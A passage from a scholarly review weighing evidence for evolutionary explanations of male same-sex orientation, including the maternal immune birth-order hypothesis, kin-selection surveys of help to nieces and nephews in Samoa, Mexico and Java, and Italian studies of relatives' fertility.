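Only one laboratory study has tested the hypothesis directly. Bogaert, Skorska and colleagues (2017), in *Male homosexuality and maternal immune responsivity to the Y-linked protein NLGN4Y*, measured antibodies to the two candidate proteins in the blood of 142 women and 12 men. The women were 72 mothers of heterosexual sons, 31 mothers of gay sons without older brothers, 23 mothers of gay sons with older brothers, and 16 women without sons.

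Women had more antibodies to NLGN4Y than men, as expected if carrying a boy provokes them. After the researchers adjusted for the number of pregnancies, mothers of gay sons had significantly higher levels than the other women, including mothers of heterosexual sons. The difference was clearest for mothers whose gay sons had older brothers.

The sons were adults when their mothers' blood was taken, so the samples cannot show how many antibodies the mothers had while carrying them, or whether any reached a fetal brain. The groups also differed, because a mother whose gay son has an older brother has had at least two sons, whereas a mother of a heterosexual son may have had only one. Adjusting for the total number of pregnancies only partly corrects for this, and mothers of two or more heterosexual sons would be a better comparison. Researchers could get stronger evidence by testing blood that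 hospitals stored during pregnancy and asking about the sons' orientation once they had grown up.

The adjustment for pregnancies raises a further problem. *Fraternal Birth Order Effect and the Maternal Immune Hypothesis*, a forum post, points out that women with more pregnancies had lower antibody levels, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.23. The hypothesis requires the opposite for pregnancies with boys, and Bogaert and Skorska wrote in 2011 that it is plausible only if the mother's response grows with each male fetus. The correlations cover all pregnancies, so they don't test this directly, but women with more pregnancies have usually carried more boys. Bogaert and colleagues suggested that pregnancy might make mothers more tolerant of the protein, which is hard to reconcile with a reaction that builds up from son to son.

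The post also argues that the adjustment helped create the main result by raising the adjusted antibody levels of women with many pregnancies, who are the most likely to have a gay son with older brothers. This can explain only a small difference, because with a correlation of −0.2, a group that averages one standard deviation more pregnancies than the rest gains 0.2 standard deviations in adjusted antibody level.

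Blanchard, who worked on the study, told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that it was very important for an independent team to repeat it with a new sample. Nearly nine years later, in September 2026, Fořt still counted only one laboratory study that directly supported the maternal immune explanation. Brock University's *New research solidifies idea that sexual orientation is biological* (2017) called the study further confirmation that men's orientation "is likely determined in the womb". That is far too much to conclude from 54 mothers of gay men, especially as older brothers probably account for only about 6% of gay men in modern families.

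### Older sisters and unborn brothers

A daughter has no Y chromosome, so under the original hypothesis older sisters should have no effect. The Dutch registers and several other data sets nevertheless link older sisters to same-sex orientation in men. Blanchard and a colleague, Lippa, suggested that a woman with more daughters has probably also had more miscarriages, including some of boys, because she has been pregnant more often. If those boys immunized her, older sisters would predict orientation only because women with more daughters tend to have miscarried more boys.

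Raymond and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on miscarriage, simulated this idea. Each mother starts with an immune response of about −5 on an arbitrary scale. Every son adds 1 and daughters add nothing. The probability that a son is gay depends on the level x that the response has reached:

probability = 1/(1 + e^−x)

A first son, with log-odds of −4, has a 1.8% chance of being gay. The chance is 4.7% for a second son and 11.9% for a third.

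Simulated gay men also had more older sisters, but only because they had more older brothers. Controlling for the number of older brothers removed this false effect only when the simulation had no miscarriages. With miscarriages, the analysis showed an effect of sisters too often, even though sisters had no effect in the model. In samples of 2,400 men, a miscarriage rate of 5% was enough to cause this. The false effect disappeared when the researchers also counted miscarried brothers.

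They then analyzed men from eight populations, including 380 they had interviewed in French Polynesia. The odds ratios below, calculated from their regression coefficients, are for having an older brother or sister instead of a younger sibling.

| Sample | Older brother | Older sister | Miscarriage rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1.38 | 1.14 | 37% |
| Czechia | 1.50 | 1.22 | 57% |
| France | 1.48 | 1.18 | 47% |
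| French Polynesia | 1.22 | 1.00 | – |
| Greece | 1.44 | 1.24 | 58% |
| Indonesia | 1.18 | 1.02 | – |
| Iran | 1.35 | 1.30 | 57% |
| Samoa | 1.19 | 1.20 | 41% |
| All eight | 1.30 | 1.21 | 48% |

In the pooled data, older sisters had a clear effect even after the researchers controlled for older brothers, and among men who had no older brothers. In individual samples, the effect was significant only in Czechia, Iran and Samoa. The last column gives the share of pregnancies that would have to end in miscarriage for unborn brothers to explain the whole effect of older sisters. Raymond and colleagues summarize the range as 37 to 57%. Reported miscarriage rates are usually 10 to 20% (about 11% in Canada and about 19% in Iran), or about 30% when researchers use sensitive methods that catch early losses. Very early losses probably shouldn't count, because the fetus has not yet made the relevant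 brain proteins.

The true requirement may be even higher. In the model's standard setting, each older brother multiplies the odds by about 2.7, compared with 1.30 in the pooled data. If the estimates used that setting, they overstate the influence of unborn brothers.

A rough calculation avoids this problem. At a miscarriage rate of 20%, there is one miscarriage for every four births, or about 0.125 miscarried boys per birth. If a miscarried boy counts as much as a born one, an older sister counts as 0.125 brothers and an older brother as 1.125. Sisters should then have about a ninth of the effect of brothers on the log-odds scale. In the pooled data they have about 70% of it, which would require more than 80% of pregnancies to miscarry. The Dutch registers give roughly 40%, which still implies a miscarriage rate of about 60%.

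Miscarriage therefore probably explains only a small part of the association with older sisters. Recruitment could explain some of the rest in the eight studies, which mostly relied on volunteers, but not in the Dutch data.

### Only children and women

In the eight samples, 46% of men who were only children were gay, compared with 36% of firstborns with younger siblings. (Both figures are high because the researchers deliberately recruited many gay men.) This difference is another difficulty for the maternal immune explanation, because a sibling born later cannot have affected the mother's immune system during an earlier pregnancy.

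Miscarriages could in principle produce this pattern too. If a woman has two pregnancies and miscarries the first, her surviving son is an only child, but her immune system may already have reacted to an earlier male fetus. If both pregnancies end in live births, a firstborn son has a younger sibling, and no pregnancy came before him. In the simulations, only children were more often gay than other firstborns once the miscarriage rate reached 10%.

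However, the observed gap is too large for miscarriages to explain. Its odds ratio is about 1.5, which is larger than the effect of one older brother. If miscarried boys counted as much as born ones, mothers of only children would need to have lost, on average, about 1.5 more boys before their son than mothers of other firstborns.

Some researchers have proposed that a separate immune reaction affects certain first pregnancies and also makes later ones less likely to succeed. One study found low birth weights among gay only children and many miscarriages among their mothers, but an earlier one found no difference in birth weight between gay and heterosexual firstborns. Social differences may also play a part, as in the Dutch data, if gay sons from larger, more traditional families are less willing to join a study.

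The hypothesis does not explain why older brothers also raised women's odds of same-sex orientation in the Dutch registers and the UK Biobank, since a female fetus has no NLGN4Y for antibodies to bind to. Kabátek and Blanchard write that the hypothesis may have to be "abandoned or else expanded". One possible expansion involves NLGN4X, a protein encoded on the X chromosome that is about 97% identical to NLGN4Y. An immune response sometimes spreads from one part of a protein to others, so a mother's antibodies might first recognize a part unique to NLGN4Y, then parts that both proteins share, and so bind in a daughter's brain.

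This idea is testable because, if it is right, mothers of lesbians should have more antibodies to the shared parts. But NLGN4X is also one of the mother's own proteins, and the immune system normally avoids attacking those. The idea also undermines the original account, in which the antibodies stop a son's brain from developing in a fully male-typical way. Attraction to women is typical of males, so the same interference would have to make daughters more male-typical in this respect.

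Kabátek and Blanchard also consider a protein whose gene lies on an autosome, so that fetuses of both sexes could carry it. Daughters as well as sons could then immunize the mother and be affected by her immune response. This has precedents in incompatibilities between a mother's blood group and her baby's, most of which involve such proteins, and in the antibodies that can cause transplant rejection, which are more common in women who have had more pregnancies. On this version, the antibodies to NLGN4Y would only be a sign that an unusually large amount of fetal material had leaked into the mother's blood, and would have no effect themselves.

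Raymond and colleagues object that most studies should have found an effect of older sisters if the expanded hypothesis were right, and they have not. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why older brothers have a larger effect than older sisters in the Dutch registers. A mixture of male and shared proteins could explain that, but such a mixture could fit almost any pattern of sibling effects. The expanded hypothesis will be hard to refute unless researchers name a particular protein and measure antibodies to it.

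Fořt mentions one more possibility, that fetal cells which settle in the mother's tissues influence later children themselves, with or without antibodies.

### Brothers as rivals

If the immune explanation is right in some form, the effect could easily be an accident. Immune memory exists because it protects people from infection, and a reaction to fetal proteins may be an occasional side effect. This side effect would reduce reproduction only slightly. Suppose that 3% of men are gay, that 6% of them are gay because they have older brothers, and that gay men have 80% fewer children. Mothers would then have about 0.14% fewer grandchildren through their sons, or 0.07% fewer overall. The overall reduction is still about 14 times the level below which chance outweighs selection, so a variant that prevented the reaction should slowly spread unless it weakened the mother's defenses or had some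 other drawback.

Others have suggested that the effect serves a purpose. In an economics working paper, *Homosexuality, birth order, and evolution*, Miller (1999) argued that a biological mechanism shifts the personalities of later-born sons in a feminine direction, which makes them less likely to waste effort competing with their brothers. Miller thought that homosexuality was probably a by-product of this mechanism, occurring when the shift went unusually far. Miller argued similarly that single gene variants make men kinder and more empathetic, and therefore better fathers and more attractive partners, while a man who inherits several of them may be gay. Parents would gain from having children with varied personalities, who do not all compete for the same place in life.

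Miller's account requires only a very small benefit. At an odds ratio of 1.22, an older brother raises a man's chance of being gay from 2% to about 2.4%. This lowers his expected number of children by about 0.3%, so a slight reduction in conflict among the great majority of later sons, who are heterosexual, would offset it. The account is also testable.

**Personality.** Heterosexual men with several older brothers should be more feminine or less competitive than other heterosexual men. The evidence on femininity is indirect and mixed. *Biodevelopmental Correlates* cites studies that link older brothers to less gender-typical behavior in childhood. But when a statistical analysis sorted its own sample of 957 Polish men into groups, the group with the highest proportion of older brothers was not the one with the most feminine childhoods.

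**Family size.** If the effect evolved to reduce competition between brothers, as Miller proposes, brothers who died young or were never born should not matter. The immune hypothesis implies that miscarried boys do matter, provided the pregnancy lasted long enough. An antibody mechanism could respond only to pregnancies, which would have been a poor guide to the number of rivals when many children died. On Miller's account, the effect might also be stronger where families are large and brothers have more rivals. In the table above, an older brother matters less in Samoa and French Polynesia than in Czechia or France, where families are smaller, but the samples differ in too many ways for this to count heavily against Miller.

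Brothers compete with each other for wives, status and often land, but mostly not with their sisters. If Miller's account is right, older sisters should therefore have little effect on men's orientation, and older brothers little effect on women's. Data from the Dutch registers and the UK Biobank contradict both expectations. Miller's account could still be right if these effects are by-products of a crude mechanism, but then they wouldn't be evidence for it.

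**Inheritance.** A shift away from competition should help most where brothers must divide an inheritance that loses value when split, such as a small farm. Tureček, Fořt and Flegr (2025), in *Crusaders, monks and family fortunes*, worked out who would gain. They considered a stronger claim than Miller's: that it can be advantageous for a later son not to reproduce at all, so that his older brother receives all the family's resources.

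Suppose a man who inherits the whole farm has k times as many surviving children as he would with half of it. If k is 1.8 and the older brother inherits everything, he has 80% more children than if the farm had been split, and the younger brother has none. The mother loses because she has fewer grandchildren in total and is equally related to all of them. The older brother gains because he is twice as closely related to his own children as to his brother's. In general, the older brother gains if k is above 1.5, the mother if it is above 2, and the younger brother only if it is above 3.

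A mother therefore gains only if doubling a son's resources more than doubles his surviving children. That might happen if half a farm is too small to support a family, but with most resources the second half adds less than the first. Resources that brothers can share without dividing, such as a good reputation, usually weaken the case further, because a childless son cannot use them to raise children.

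Tureček and colleagues conclude that if the birth-order effect is a form of manipulation, it mainly benefits the older brother. Genes active in him as a fetus would provoke a reaction in his mother that later affects his younger brother. When k is between 1.5 and 2, this harms the mother, and selection should favor mothers who resist it. In extreme cases, where k is above 3, the younger brother's own genes could also benefit, and his mother's antibodies might act as a signal he responds to.

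The small size of the effect is a serious objection to this stronger claim. If families gained much from a younger son who had no children, selection should have produced a mechanism that worked more often than once in about 230 cases. Customs such as leaving everything to the eldest son also concentrate a family's wealth, without any change in orientation. Nobody seems to have tested whether the birth-order effect is larger in families or societies where brothers inherit land.

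### Why a regular cause is not evidence of function

A man's odds of same-sex orientation rise with each older brother, the pattern appears in many countries, and there may be a specific mechanism behind it, but none of this shows that the effect has a function. Hemolytic disease of the newborn has all these features. It becomes more likely with later pregnancies, it depends on the mother's immune memory, and doctors can predict which babies are at risk, yet it kills babies and benefits no one. Achondroplasia becomes more likely as fathers age, though older fathers gain nothing from it.

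Identifying the mechanism would meet only one of the tests illustrated by the ruffs and lizards. To show a function, researchers would also have to find that mothers with the reaction have more surviving grandchildren than similar mothers without it, or that the reaction is stronger where rivalry between brothers does more harm. They have found neither, but they have hardly looked. If the immune system is involved at all, the simpler explanation for now is that the effect is an accident of the immune reaction.

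## Surveys of help given to nieces and nephews

A man with few children or none can still pass on his genes by helping relatives who carry copies of them. Kin selection favors traits that help relatives in this way, and it is one of the oldest evolutionary explanations for same-sex orientation. This explanation predicts that gay men do more for their relatives than other men do, and that those relatives raise more children as a result. Researchers have tested the first prediction in at least ten countries but have hardly tested the second.

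### What Hamilton's rule demands

In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out how much good a costly act of help has to do. A gene variant that makes its carriers help a relative spreads if

rB > C

Here C is the number of children the helper forgoes, B is the number of extra children the relative raises because of the help, and r is the relatedness between the two. For full siblings r is ½, so a man breaks even with two extra nieces or nephews for every child he forgoes, as in the earlier example. A niece who would have grown up anyway does not count, however much her uncle spends on her. Help that a heterosexual uncle would also have given does not count either.

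In a stable population, people have on average two children who grow up to reproduce. A man with 80% fewer has 0.4, so he needs 3.2 extra nieces or nephews to make up for the missing 1.6 children. *Kin Selection and Male Homosexual Preference in Indonesia* (Nila, Barthes and colleagues, 2018) points out that a man with no children needs four. If he can help only half-siblings, both figures double.

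This would take a lot of help from an uncle. Suppose he has two siblings who would each raise two children without him. With his help, they would have to raise 7.2 children between them instead of four. The target is easier to reach where many children die. If each sibling has six children and only two would survive without his help, eight of his nieces and nephews would die, and he would have to save 3.2 of them, or 40%.

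Spreading the genetic influence over thousands of variants doesn't reduce the amount of help each gay carrier would have to give, although it makes some other explanations easier. A variant that slightly raises the chance of being gay reduces fertility only in the few carriers who become gay, but only those carriers give the extra help, so each of them still has to make up for 1.6 children.

### Whose interest the help serves

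The biologist E. O. Wilson proposed in 1975 that gay people in ancestral societies had helped their relatives in this way. *La paradoja evolutiva de la homosexualidad masculina* (Jelenkovic, Zorrotzua and Rebato, 2025), a Spanish-language review, suggests that a man without children could have hunted for his siblings' families, worked around the home, nursed the sick and injured, or held a respected position such as shaman.

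In Wilson's version, the man gives up reproduction, and the genes responsible spread only if his own inclusive fitness rises. Ryabko and Reznikova distinguish this from a version by the biologist Robert Trivers (1974), in which parents steer a child toward helping. Such help can benefit the parents even when it lowers the son's inclusive fitness. In the earlier example, where the son has 80% fewer children, his parents gain if his help adds more than 1.6 grandchildren through his siblings, but he gains only if it adds more than 3.2. Between those figures, selection favors both steering by parents and resistance by sons.

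A son might also help his parents raise his younger brothers and sisters. *Fertility of Czech Gay and Straight Men, Women, and Their Relatives* notes that this could benefit the parents, who share half their gene variants with a child but only a quarter with a grandchild. For them, 0.8 extra children would make up for 1.6 missing grandchildren. The son would need 1.6 extra siblings, because he is as closely related to a full sibling as to a child. But a young man can help with his siblings and still have children later, so such help hardly requires a lifelong orientation.

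### Willingness to help

Most of the surveys use versions of a questionnaire that Bobrow and Bailey designed for an American study in 2001. To measure "avuncular", or uncle-like, tendencies, researchers ask people how willing they are to help their nieces and nephews, for example by babysitting, buying toys or paying medical bills. People also answer questions about their generosity toward the family in general and the help they receive from it. The table gives the sample sizes that Jelenkovic and colleagues report.

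| Survey | Males attracted to men | Heterosexual men | Were the first group more willing to help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2001 | 66 | 57 | No |
| United Kingdom, 2005 | 60 | 50 | No |
| Samoa, five studies, 2007–2013 | 38–204 | 43–272 | Yes |
| Italy, 2016 | 64 | 64 | No |
| Spain, 2016 | 56 | 56 | No |
| Urak Lawoi people, Thailand, 2016 | 19 | 19 | No |
| Java, Indonesia, 2018 (includes bisexual men) | 116 | 62 | Yes |
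| Istmo Zapotec people, Mexico, 2022 | 212 | 172 | Yes |

In the American survey, gay men were no more generous or avuncular than heterosexual men. They were more distant from their families and gave significantly less money to their oldest and youngest siblings. Rahman and Hull found no differences in their 2005 British survey. Later surveys in Canada and Japan also found gay men no more willing to help.

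The first positive result came from Samoa, where males attracted to men usually belong to a recognized category called fa'afafine, meaning "in the manner of a woman". Vasey, Pocock and VanderLaan (2007), in *Kin selection and male androphilia in Samoan fa'afafine*, found that fa'afafine were 0.74 standard deviations more willing than heterosexual men to help their nieces and nephews. On a scale from 1 to 7, fa'afafine rated their willingness to babysit for an evening at 6.4 on average, compared with 5.6 for heterosexual men. For helping to pay for a child's education, the averages were 6.7 and 5.7.

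However, the fa'afafine did not report giving more money. Vasey and colleagues asked how much participants had given their mother, father, oldest sibling and youngest sibling over the past year. The fa'afafine's average was lower in all four cases, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In a later study, they reported giving more money to their nieces than Samoan men or women did.

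None of the fa'afafine in the first study had children, while 58% of the heterosexual men did. The fa'afafine might therefore have been more willing to help simply because they had no children to look after. *The Evolution of Male Androphilia*, a University of Lethbridge summary of the Samoan research, reports that later studies found fa'afafine more willing to help nieces and nephews than childless heterosexual men too. This is better evidence, but many childless heterosexual men expect to have a family later and have reason to save for it. Heterosexual men who are sure they will never have children would be a fairer comparison.

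The Samoan research also bears on Trivers's version. Some writers have claimed that Samoan parents bring up a son as a fa'afafine when they have too few daughters to do the housework. None of the Samoans Vasey and colleagues interviewed suggested this, and fa'afafine found the idea puzzling. Parents seem instead to notice that a boy already behaves in a feminine way. This is evidence against parents deliberately steering a son, but not against an influence they are unaware of, such as one in the womb.

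### Signs of design

Greater willingness to help could be a side effect of having free time and money. Vasey and VanderLaan therefore looked for signs that selection had shaped fa'afafine as helpers. *The Cross-Cultural Correlates and Evolution of Male Androphilia* (Gómez Jiménez, 2022) reviews their findings. Samoan men and women were less willing to help nieces and nephews when they were in a relationship, but fa'afafine were not. Fa'afafine also favored their sisters' children and their younger relatives more than other Samoans did. Both preferences make evolutionary sense because a sister's child is certain to be a relative and young children are at greater risk of dying.

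In the finding that received the most attention, Samoan men and women who were willing to help their nieces and nephews also tended to be willing to help unrelated children, but this link was weaker among fa'afafine. Vasey and VanderLaan took this to mean that fa'afafine direct their help more precisely to kin.

Results elsewhere make that interpretation doubtful. In one Canadian survey, gay men showed the same weak link but were no more willing to help their relatives, so the link need not be part of a helping role. Gómez Jiménez found it in only one of two groups of Mexican males attracted to men, and that group's scores for helping relatives were bunched near the top of the scale, which by itself weakens a correlation. Nila and colleagues found no sign of a preference for sisters' children in Java, so that preference is not general either.

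The Mexican study concerned muxes, which is what the Istmo Zapotec of Oaxaca call males attracted to men. Some muxes present as feminine (*muxe gunaa*) and others as masculine (*muxe nguiiu*). Gómez Jiménez interviewed 106 of each. The masculine muxes averaged 6.3 out of 7 for willingness to help nieces and nephews, the feminine muxes 6.1, women 6.0 and heterosexual men 5.7. Heterosexual men were also the least willing to help unrelated children, so part of the difference is their general reluctance to help children. Both groups of muxes still scored higher than men and women after an adjustment for this.

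Gómez Jiménez then surveyed sisters to check whether willingness led to action. On a scale from 1 to 5, 96 women with a muxe sibling rated that sibling's help with childcare at 2.7 on average. Another 65 women, who had only heterosexual brothers, rated the brother they felt closest to at 2.4. Asking the second group about their closest brother probably made the gap look smaller than it is. The difference was statistically significant only when both kinds of muxe were combined, but sisters' ratings are better evidence than people's own accounts of how helpful they are.

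Most of this support comes from Vasey and his colleagues and former students, who also published the negative results from Canada and Japan. The Javanese survey is the main independent confirmation.

### From help to surviving children

Help affects selection only if it increases the number of nieces and nephews who survive and reproduce. Nila and colleagues tried to measure this in Java, with 82 gay, 34 bisexual and 62 heterosexual men. They combined the gay and bisexual men into one group, as the two did not differ on any of the measures.

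These men were more willing than heterosexual men to help nieces and nephews. They were not significantly more likely to give them money, but those who did gave about 2.7 times as much. The analysis accounted for the gay men's higher incomes. At the sample's average age, the gay and bisexual men had 79% fewer children than heterosexual men, close to the 80% in the example above. By age 40, the difference was 1.27 children.

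To make up for this, each would have needed about 2.5 extra nieces or nephews. Nila and colleagues counted only brothers' children, because sisters of gay men might be more fertile for genetic reasons. In their model, the greater willingness and larger gifts accounted for 0.5 extra nieces or nephews, or 20% of what Hamilton's rule requires. Another 0.8 remained unexplained, and might reflect help that the questions didn't cover, or brothers who were more successful at attracting partners.

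Even 20% may be too high. Men with more nieces and nephews were more willing to help them, but having many could have caused that willingness rather than resulted from it. The figure could also be too low, because the participants were only 31 on average and had much of their help still to give, and because a count of children leaves out any benefit to the children's later health or chances of marriage. The estimate is rough, but the true figure would have to be five times higher for help alone to explain the orientation.

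In the Mexican data, any effect also appears small. Sisters of muxes had 2.26 children on average and the other women had 1.98, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it were real and entirely due to help, a muxe with 80% fewer children would need more than eleven siblings to offset the loss. Sisters who received more help also did not have more children (the correlation was −0.03). The data show no sign that help led to more births, though it might have kept some children alive or improved their prospects.

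In the Association for Psychological Science's *Study Reveals Potential Evolutionary Role for Same-Sex Attraction*, Vasey says that fa'afafine would have to be "super uncles" for kin selection to be the only explanation. He thinks their help probably contributes to the survival of the genes but is "unlikely to entirely offset the costs of not reproducing". The article states that a childless fa'afafine needs two extra nieces or nephews, but that is the number for each child forgone. The total needed is about four, which further justifies Vasey's caution.

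A partial benefit from helping nieces and nephews would reduce the puzzle but not solve it. If gay people have 80% fewer children, the variant described earlier, which raises a carrier's chance of being gay from 3% to 3.3%, leaves carriers with 0.24% fewer children on average. If help makes up for a fifth of that, the loss is 0.19%, still far too large for chance to outweigh selection. Some other benefit, or new mutations, would have to explain why such variants persist.

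In *Fecundity of Paternal and Maternal Non-Parental Female Relatives of Homosexual and Heterosexual Men*, Camperio Ciani and Pellizzari (2012) object that kin selection cannot explain why the trait is rare everywhere and stable in frequency. It could in principle, if help is worth most where gay relatives are rare, as in the earlier model. None of these surveys tested that condition.

### Do close-knit societies resemble ancestral ones?

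Defenders of kin selection reply that a tendency to help that evolved in close-knit groups might not appear in rich countries, where relatives often live far apart, families are small, and some reject their gay members. Samoan families are large, usually live close together and mostly accept fa'afafine, so Vasey and colleagues consider Samoa a more suitable place for a test. They add that transgender forms of male androphilia, like that of most fa'afafine, may be the ancestral ones. Gómez Jiménez cites a comparison in which societies with such forms had more of the social conditions thought to be typical of early humans.

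The argument is reasonable, since many evolved tendencies need the right surroundings to develop. But separate tests of its parts have given it little support. *Does Geographic Proximity Influence The Expression of Avuncular Tendencies in Canadian Androphilic Males?* (Abild, VanderLaan and Vasey, 2014) examined whether distance from relatives explained the Canadian result, and gay men still showed no extra willingness to help. The result was also negative in Japan, which has a more collectivist culture than Western countries. In Java, where the result was positive, acceptance is limited. Only about 30% of the gay and bisexual men said their father knew about their orientation, and they got on worse with their fathers and siblings than heterosexual men did.

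In the 2016 survey, men of either orientation among the Urak Lawoi, a traditional fishing people in Thailand, were more willing to help relatives than Italians or Spaniards, but those attracted to men were no more willing than those attracted to women. With only 19 men in each group, the survey had about a 40% chance of missing a difference as large as the one in the first Samoan study, so the result is weak evidence by itself. Still, gay men may not help more than others even in a society where everyone helps their relatives, and only the additional help counts toward Hamilton's rule.

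Samoa is also not a hunter-gatherer society. The questionnaire covers school fees, day care and medical bills, and a tendency to pay these is only indirect evidence of what an uncle would have done 50,000 years ago.

ProSocial World's *Developing Kinship* (2026) describes a newer version of the argument, the "adaptive feminine phenotype model", in which helping relatives develops together with empathy, nurturing and other traits more typical of girls. Adults who were feminine boys and are attracted to men often recall worrying about their parents and siblings when separated from them as children. In Samoa, fa'afafine who remembered more of this concern and more feminine behavior in childhood were more willing to help as adults. On this model, Western gay men help less because they become less feminine as they grow up, and because their surroundings discourage femininity and close ties with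 relatives.

Gómez Jiménez predicted from the model that only feminine muxes would be unusually willing to help, but masculine muxes had the highest scores. In Java, the results did not change when the researchers left out the 11 participants who belonged to a traditional third gender. In a 2025 study in northern Thailand by Hu, VanderLaan and colleagues, both gay men and transfeminine people reported more willingness to help relatives than others did, according to ProSocial World. The evidence for extra helping therefore no longer depends on people in a transgender role, and these findings count against the idea that femininity is necessary for it.

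### Social roles and the need for same-sex attraction

People may help their relatives because others expect it of them. The Istmo Zapotec believe that sons and daughters will marry and leave home, while a muxe will stay and look after the parents in old age. ProSocial World quotes a mother in Chiang Mai who hopes that her feminine seven-year-old will one day support the family by dancing. A child who grows up with such expectations might become a devoted uncle without any evolved tendency to help relatives.

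According to the University of Lethbridge summary, the Samoan research has ruled this out, along with childlessness, femininity, a general interest in children and a wish to give socially acceptable answers. That conclusion covers only Samoa, and questionnaires are a limited way to rule out influences that begin in childhood. The reason for the help matters to whether selection favored the orientation because of the help, but it doesn't change the help's effect on selection, because a niece who survives carries the same genes whether her uncle acted from instinct or duty.

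It is also unclear why a helper should be attracted to his own sex, since a man with little interest in sex would have as few children and more time for his family. The Samoan studies make this harder to explain, because fa'afafine were as involved in romantic and sexual relationships as other Samoans. Worker ants, by comparison, do not spend effort on courtship. A defender could reply that evolution works with existing traits, and that redirecting attraction may be easier than removing it. That is possible, but the help would then explain only why selection did not eliminate the orientation, not why helpers are attracted to their own sex in the first place.

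The anthropologist Dickemann raised broader objections in 1995, arguing that Wilson's version rested on five unstated assumptions: that homosexuality is a single phenomenon, has a direct genetic origin, occurs at similar rates in all societies and periods, brings no direct reproductive gain, and must therefore benefit relatives. Dickemann traced these assumptions to modern Western stereotypes and concluded that the hypothesis had no scientific merit.

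Kin selection does not depend on most of these assumptions. It requires some heritability, which the twin studies found, but not a direct genetic origin. Rates can vary between places, and gay men can have some children, which lowers the number of extra nieces and nephews their help must produce. The first assumption is more of a problem, because a helping role might fit exclusive attraction to men but not bisexuality, and these surveys include almost no data on women attracted to women.

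Dickemann was right that a trait's persistence does not mean that relatives must gain from it, since the mutation models show that a trait can persist without benefiting anyone. But the hypothesis is more than a stereotype, because it predicts something that researchers can count. A stronger test would compare nieces and nephews born before and after an uncle was old enough to help, in families that lived near him and families that did not. If his help matters, more children should survive in the nearby families once he is grown, whereas distance should make no difference if his siblings are simply more fertile.

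## Family trees and the fertility of relatives

Gay men's relatives might have more children even without the men's help. If a gene variant makes men more likely to be gay and women more fertile, it can persist because the women who carry it have more children. Researchers have looked for this kind of sexually antagonistic selection mainly by asking gay and heterosexual men how many children their mothers, aunts and grandmothers had.

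### Which relatives should have more children

A variant on the X chromosome should affect the two sides of a family differently. A man gets his only X chromosome from his mother, so if he has the variant, she has it too. If she got it from her father, all her sisters have it, because he had only one X chromosome to pass on. If she got it from her mother, about half her sisters have it. The chance of sharing the man's variant is therefore ¾ for a maternal aunt, ½ for a maternal grandmother and ¼ for a maternal uncle. His father's relatives are no more likely to carry it than anyone else, because a father gives his son a Y chromosome rather than an X.

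*Fecundity of Paternal and Maternal Non-Parental Female Relatives* distinguishes three explanations by how many children gay men's aunts and grandmothers have. Extra children only on the mother's side would support the X-linked model, while extra children on both sides would support heterozygote advantage. If neither side has more, the large families of some gay men's mothers are probably a side effect of the link between having older brothers and being gay.

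In the X-linked example used earlier, women with the variant have 10% more children, and 2.4% of men are gay because of it. All gay men's mothers carry the variant, but so do about 23% of women in general, so gay men's mothers should have about 8% more children than other men's mothers. For maternal aunts, the difference should be about 6%. If women with the variant had 20% more children instead, the difference for mothers would fall to about 4%, because the variant would spread to most women.

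### The Italian family studies

The first data came from Camperio-Ciani, Corna and Capiluppi (2004), in *Evidence for maternally inherited factors favouring male homosexuality and promoting female fecundity*. They recruited 98 gay men through gay associations and discotheques in northern Italy, and 100 heterosexual men of similar age through after-work clubs and discotheques. Including relatives, the sample covered more than 4,600 people. Gay men's mothers had 2.69 children on average, compared with 2.32 for heterosexual men's mothers, and their maternal aunts had 1.98 compared with 1.51. The number of children did not differ significantly for paternal aunts or for uncles on either side.

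The same research program later reported similar results from other samples, which Camperio Ciani lists in the 2026 reassessment. In each cell below, the first figure is the average number of children for relatives of gay men, and the second is for the comparison group.

| Sample | Mothers | Maternal aunts | Paternal aunts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004: 98 gay and 100 heterosexual men | 2.69, 2.32 | 1.98, 1.51 | 1.75, 1.94 |
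| 2009: 152 gay and 98 heterosexual men, partly the 2004 sample | 2.73, 2.07 | 1.96, 1.43 | No significant difference |
| 2009: 65 gay, 86 bisexual and 88 heterosexual men, a separate sample | 2.63, 2.09 | – | – |
| 2012: 61 maternal relatives of gay men and 100 other women | 2.51, 2.10 | 2.33, 1.47 | – |
| 2012: 264 gay and 240 heterosexual men, partly earlier samples | – | 1.96, 1.54 | 1.83, 1.83 |

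These five confirmations are only partly independent, because some of the families appear more than once and the investigators and methods recur. But some of the studies used new samples to test new predictions. In the separate 2009 sample, bisexual men's mothers had an average of 2.67 children, about as many as gay men's mothers, although only the gay men had more older brothers than expected. This suggests that older brothers do not fully explain the mothers' larger families.

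In *Factors associated with higher fecundity in female maternal relatives of homosexual men* (2012), Camperio Ciani, Fontanesi and colleagues studied gay men's mothers and maternal aunts directly, looking for a way in which a genetic variant might raise fertility. These women had fewer complicated pregnancies than other women, were more extraverted, and had more often divorced or separated. Any of these differences could be due to chance, since the researchers made many comparisons and the sample included only 12 aunts of gay men.

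### Mothers and aunts as evidence

A mother's family size is a poor test because, as the sibling counts showed, an older-brother effect alone can make gay men's mothers look unusually fertile. Studying only firstborn men avoids this problem, but the results conflict. The mothers of firstborn gay men had slightly more children than those of firstborn heterosexual men in the 2004 sample (1.94 compared with 1.77, not significant) and in the enlarged 2009 sample (1.78 compared with 1.54, significant). Raymond and colleagues note that Blanchard found no such advantage in archived data, while another team reached the opposite conclusion. Camperio Ciani and Pellizzari object that in some of Blanchard's samples the heterosexual men were more than ten years younger than the gay men, and that the correction for age may have inflated the fertility of the heterosexual men's mothers. In the eight samples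 from the miscarriage research, however, only children were more often gay than firstborns with younger siblings, the opposite of what we would expect if gay men's mothers were unusually fertile.

Aunts are better evidence than mothers, because having a nephew with many older brothers doesn't in itself mean an aunt has more children. But Raymond and colleagues point out that sisters tend to have families of similar size, so an older-brother effect alone could make gay men's maternal aunts look more fertile. This bias is probably small. If sisters' family sizes correlate at 0.15 and gay men's mothers have 0.37 more children than other mothers, gay men's maternal aunts should have only about 0.06 more. The difference reported in 2004 was 0.47. As Camperio-Ciani and colleagues argued, family resemblance also doesn't explain why paternal aunts show no increase.

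### Differences too large for the model

The Italian data on aunts present a different difficulty. Under X-linkage, maternal aunts should show a smaller increase than mothers, because only three quarters of them share the variant. In the 2004 sample, however, gay men's mothers had 16% more children than heterosexual men's mothers, while gay men's maternal aunts had 31% more than heterosexual men's maternal aunts. The increase was also larger for aunts than for mothers in the two other samples with both figures.

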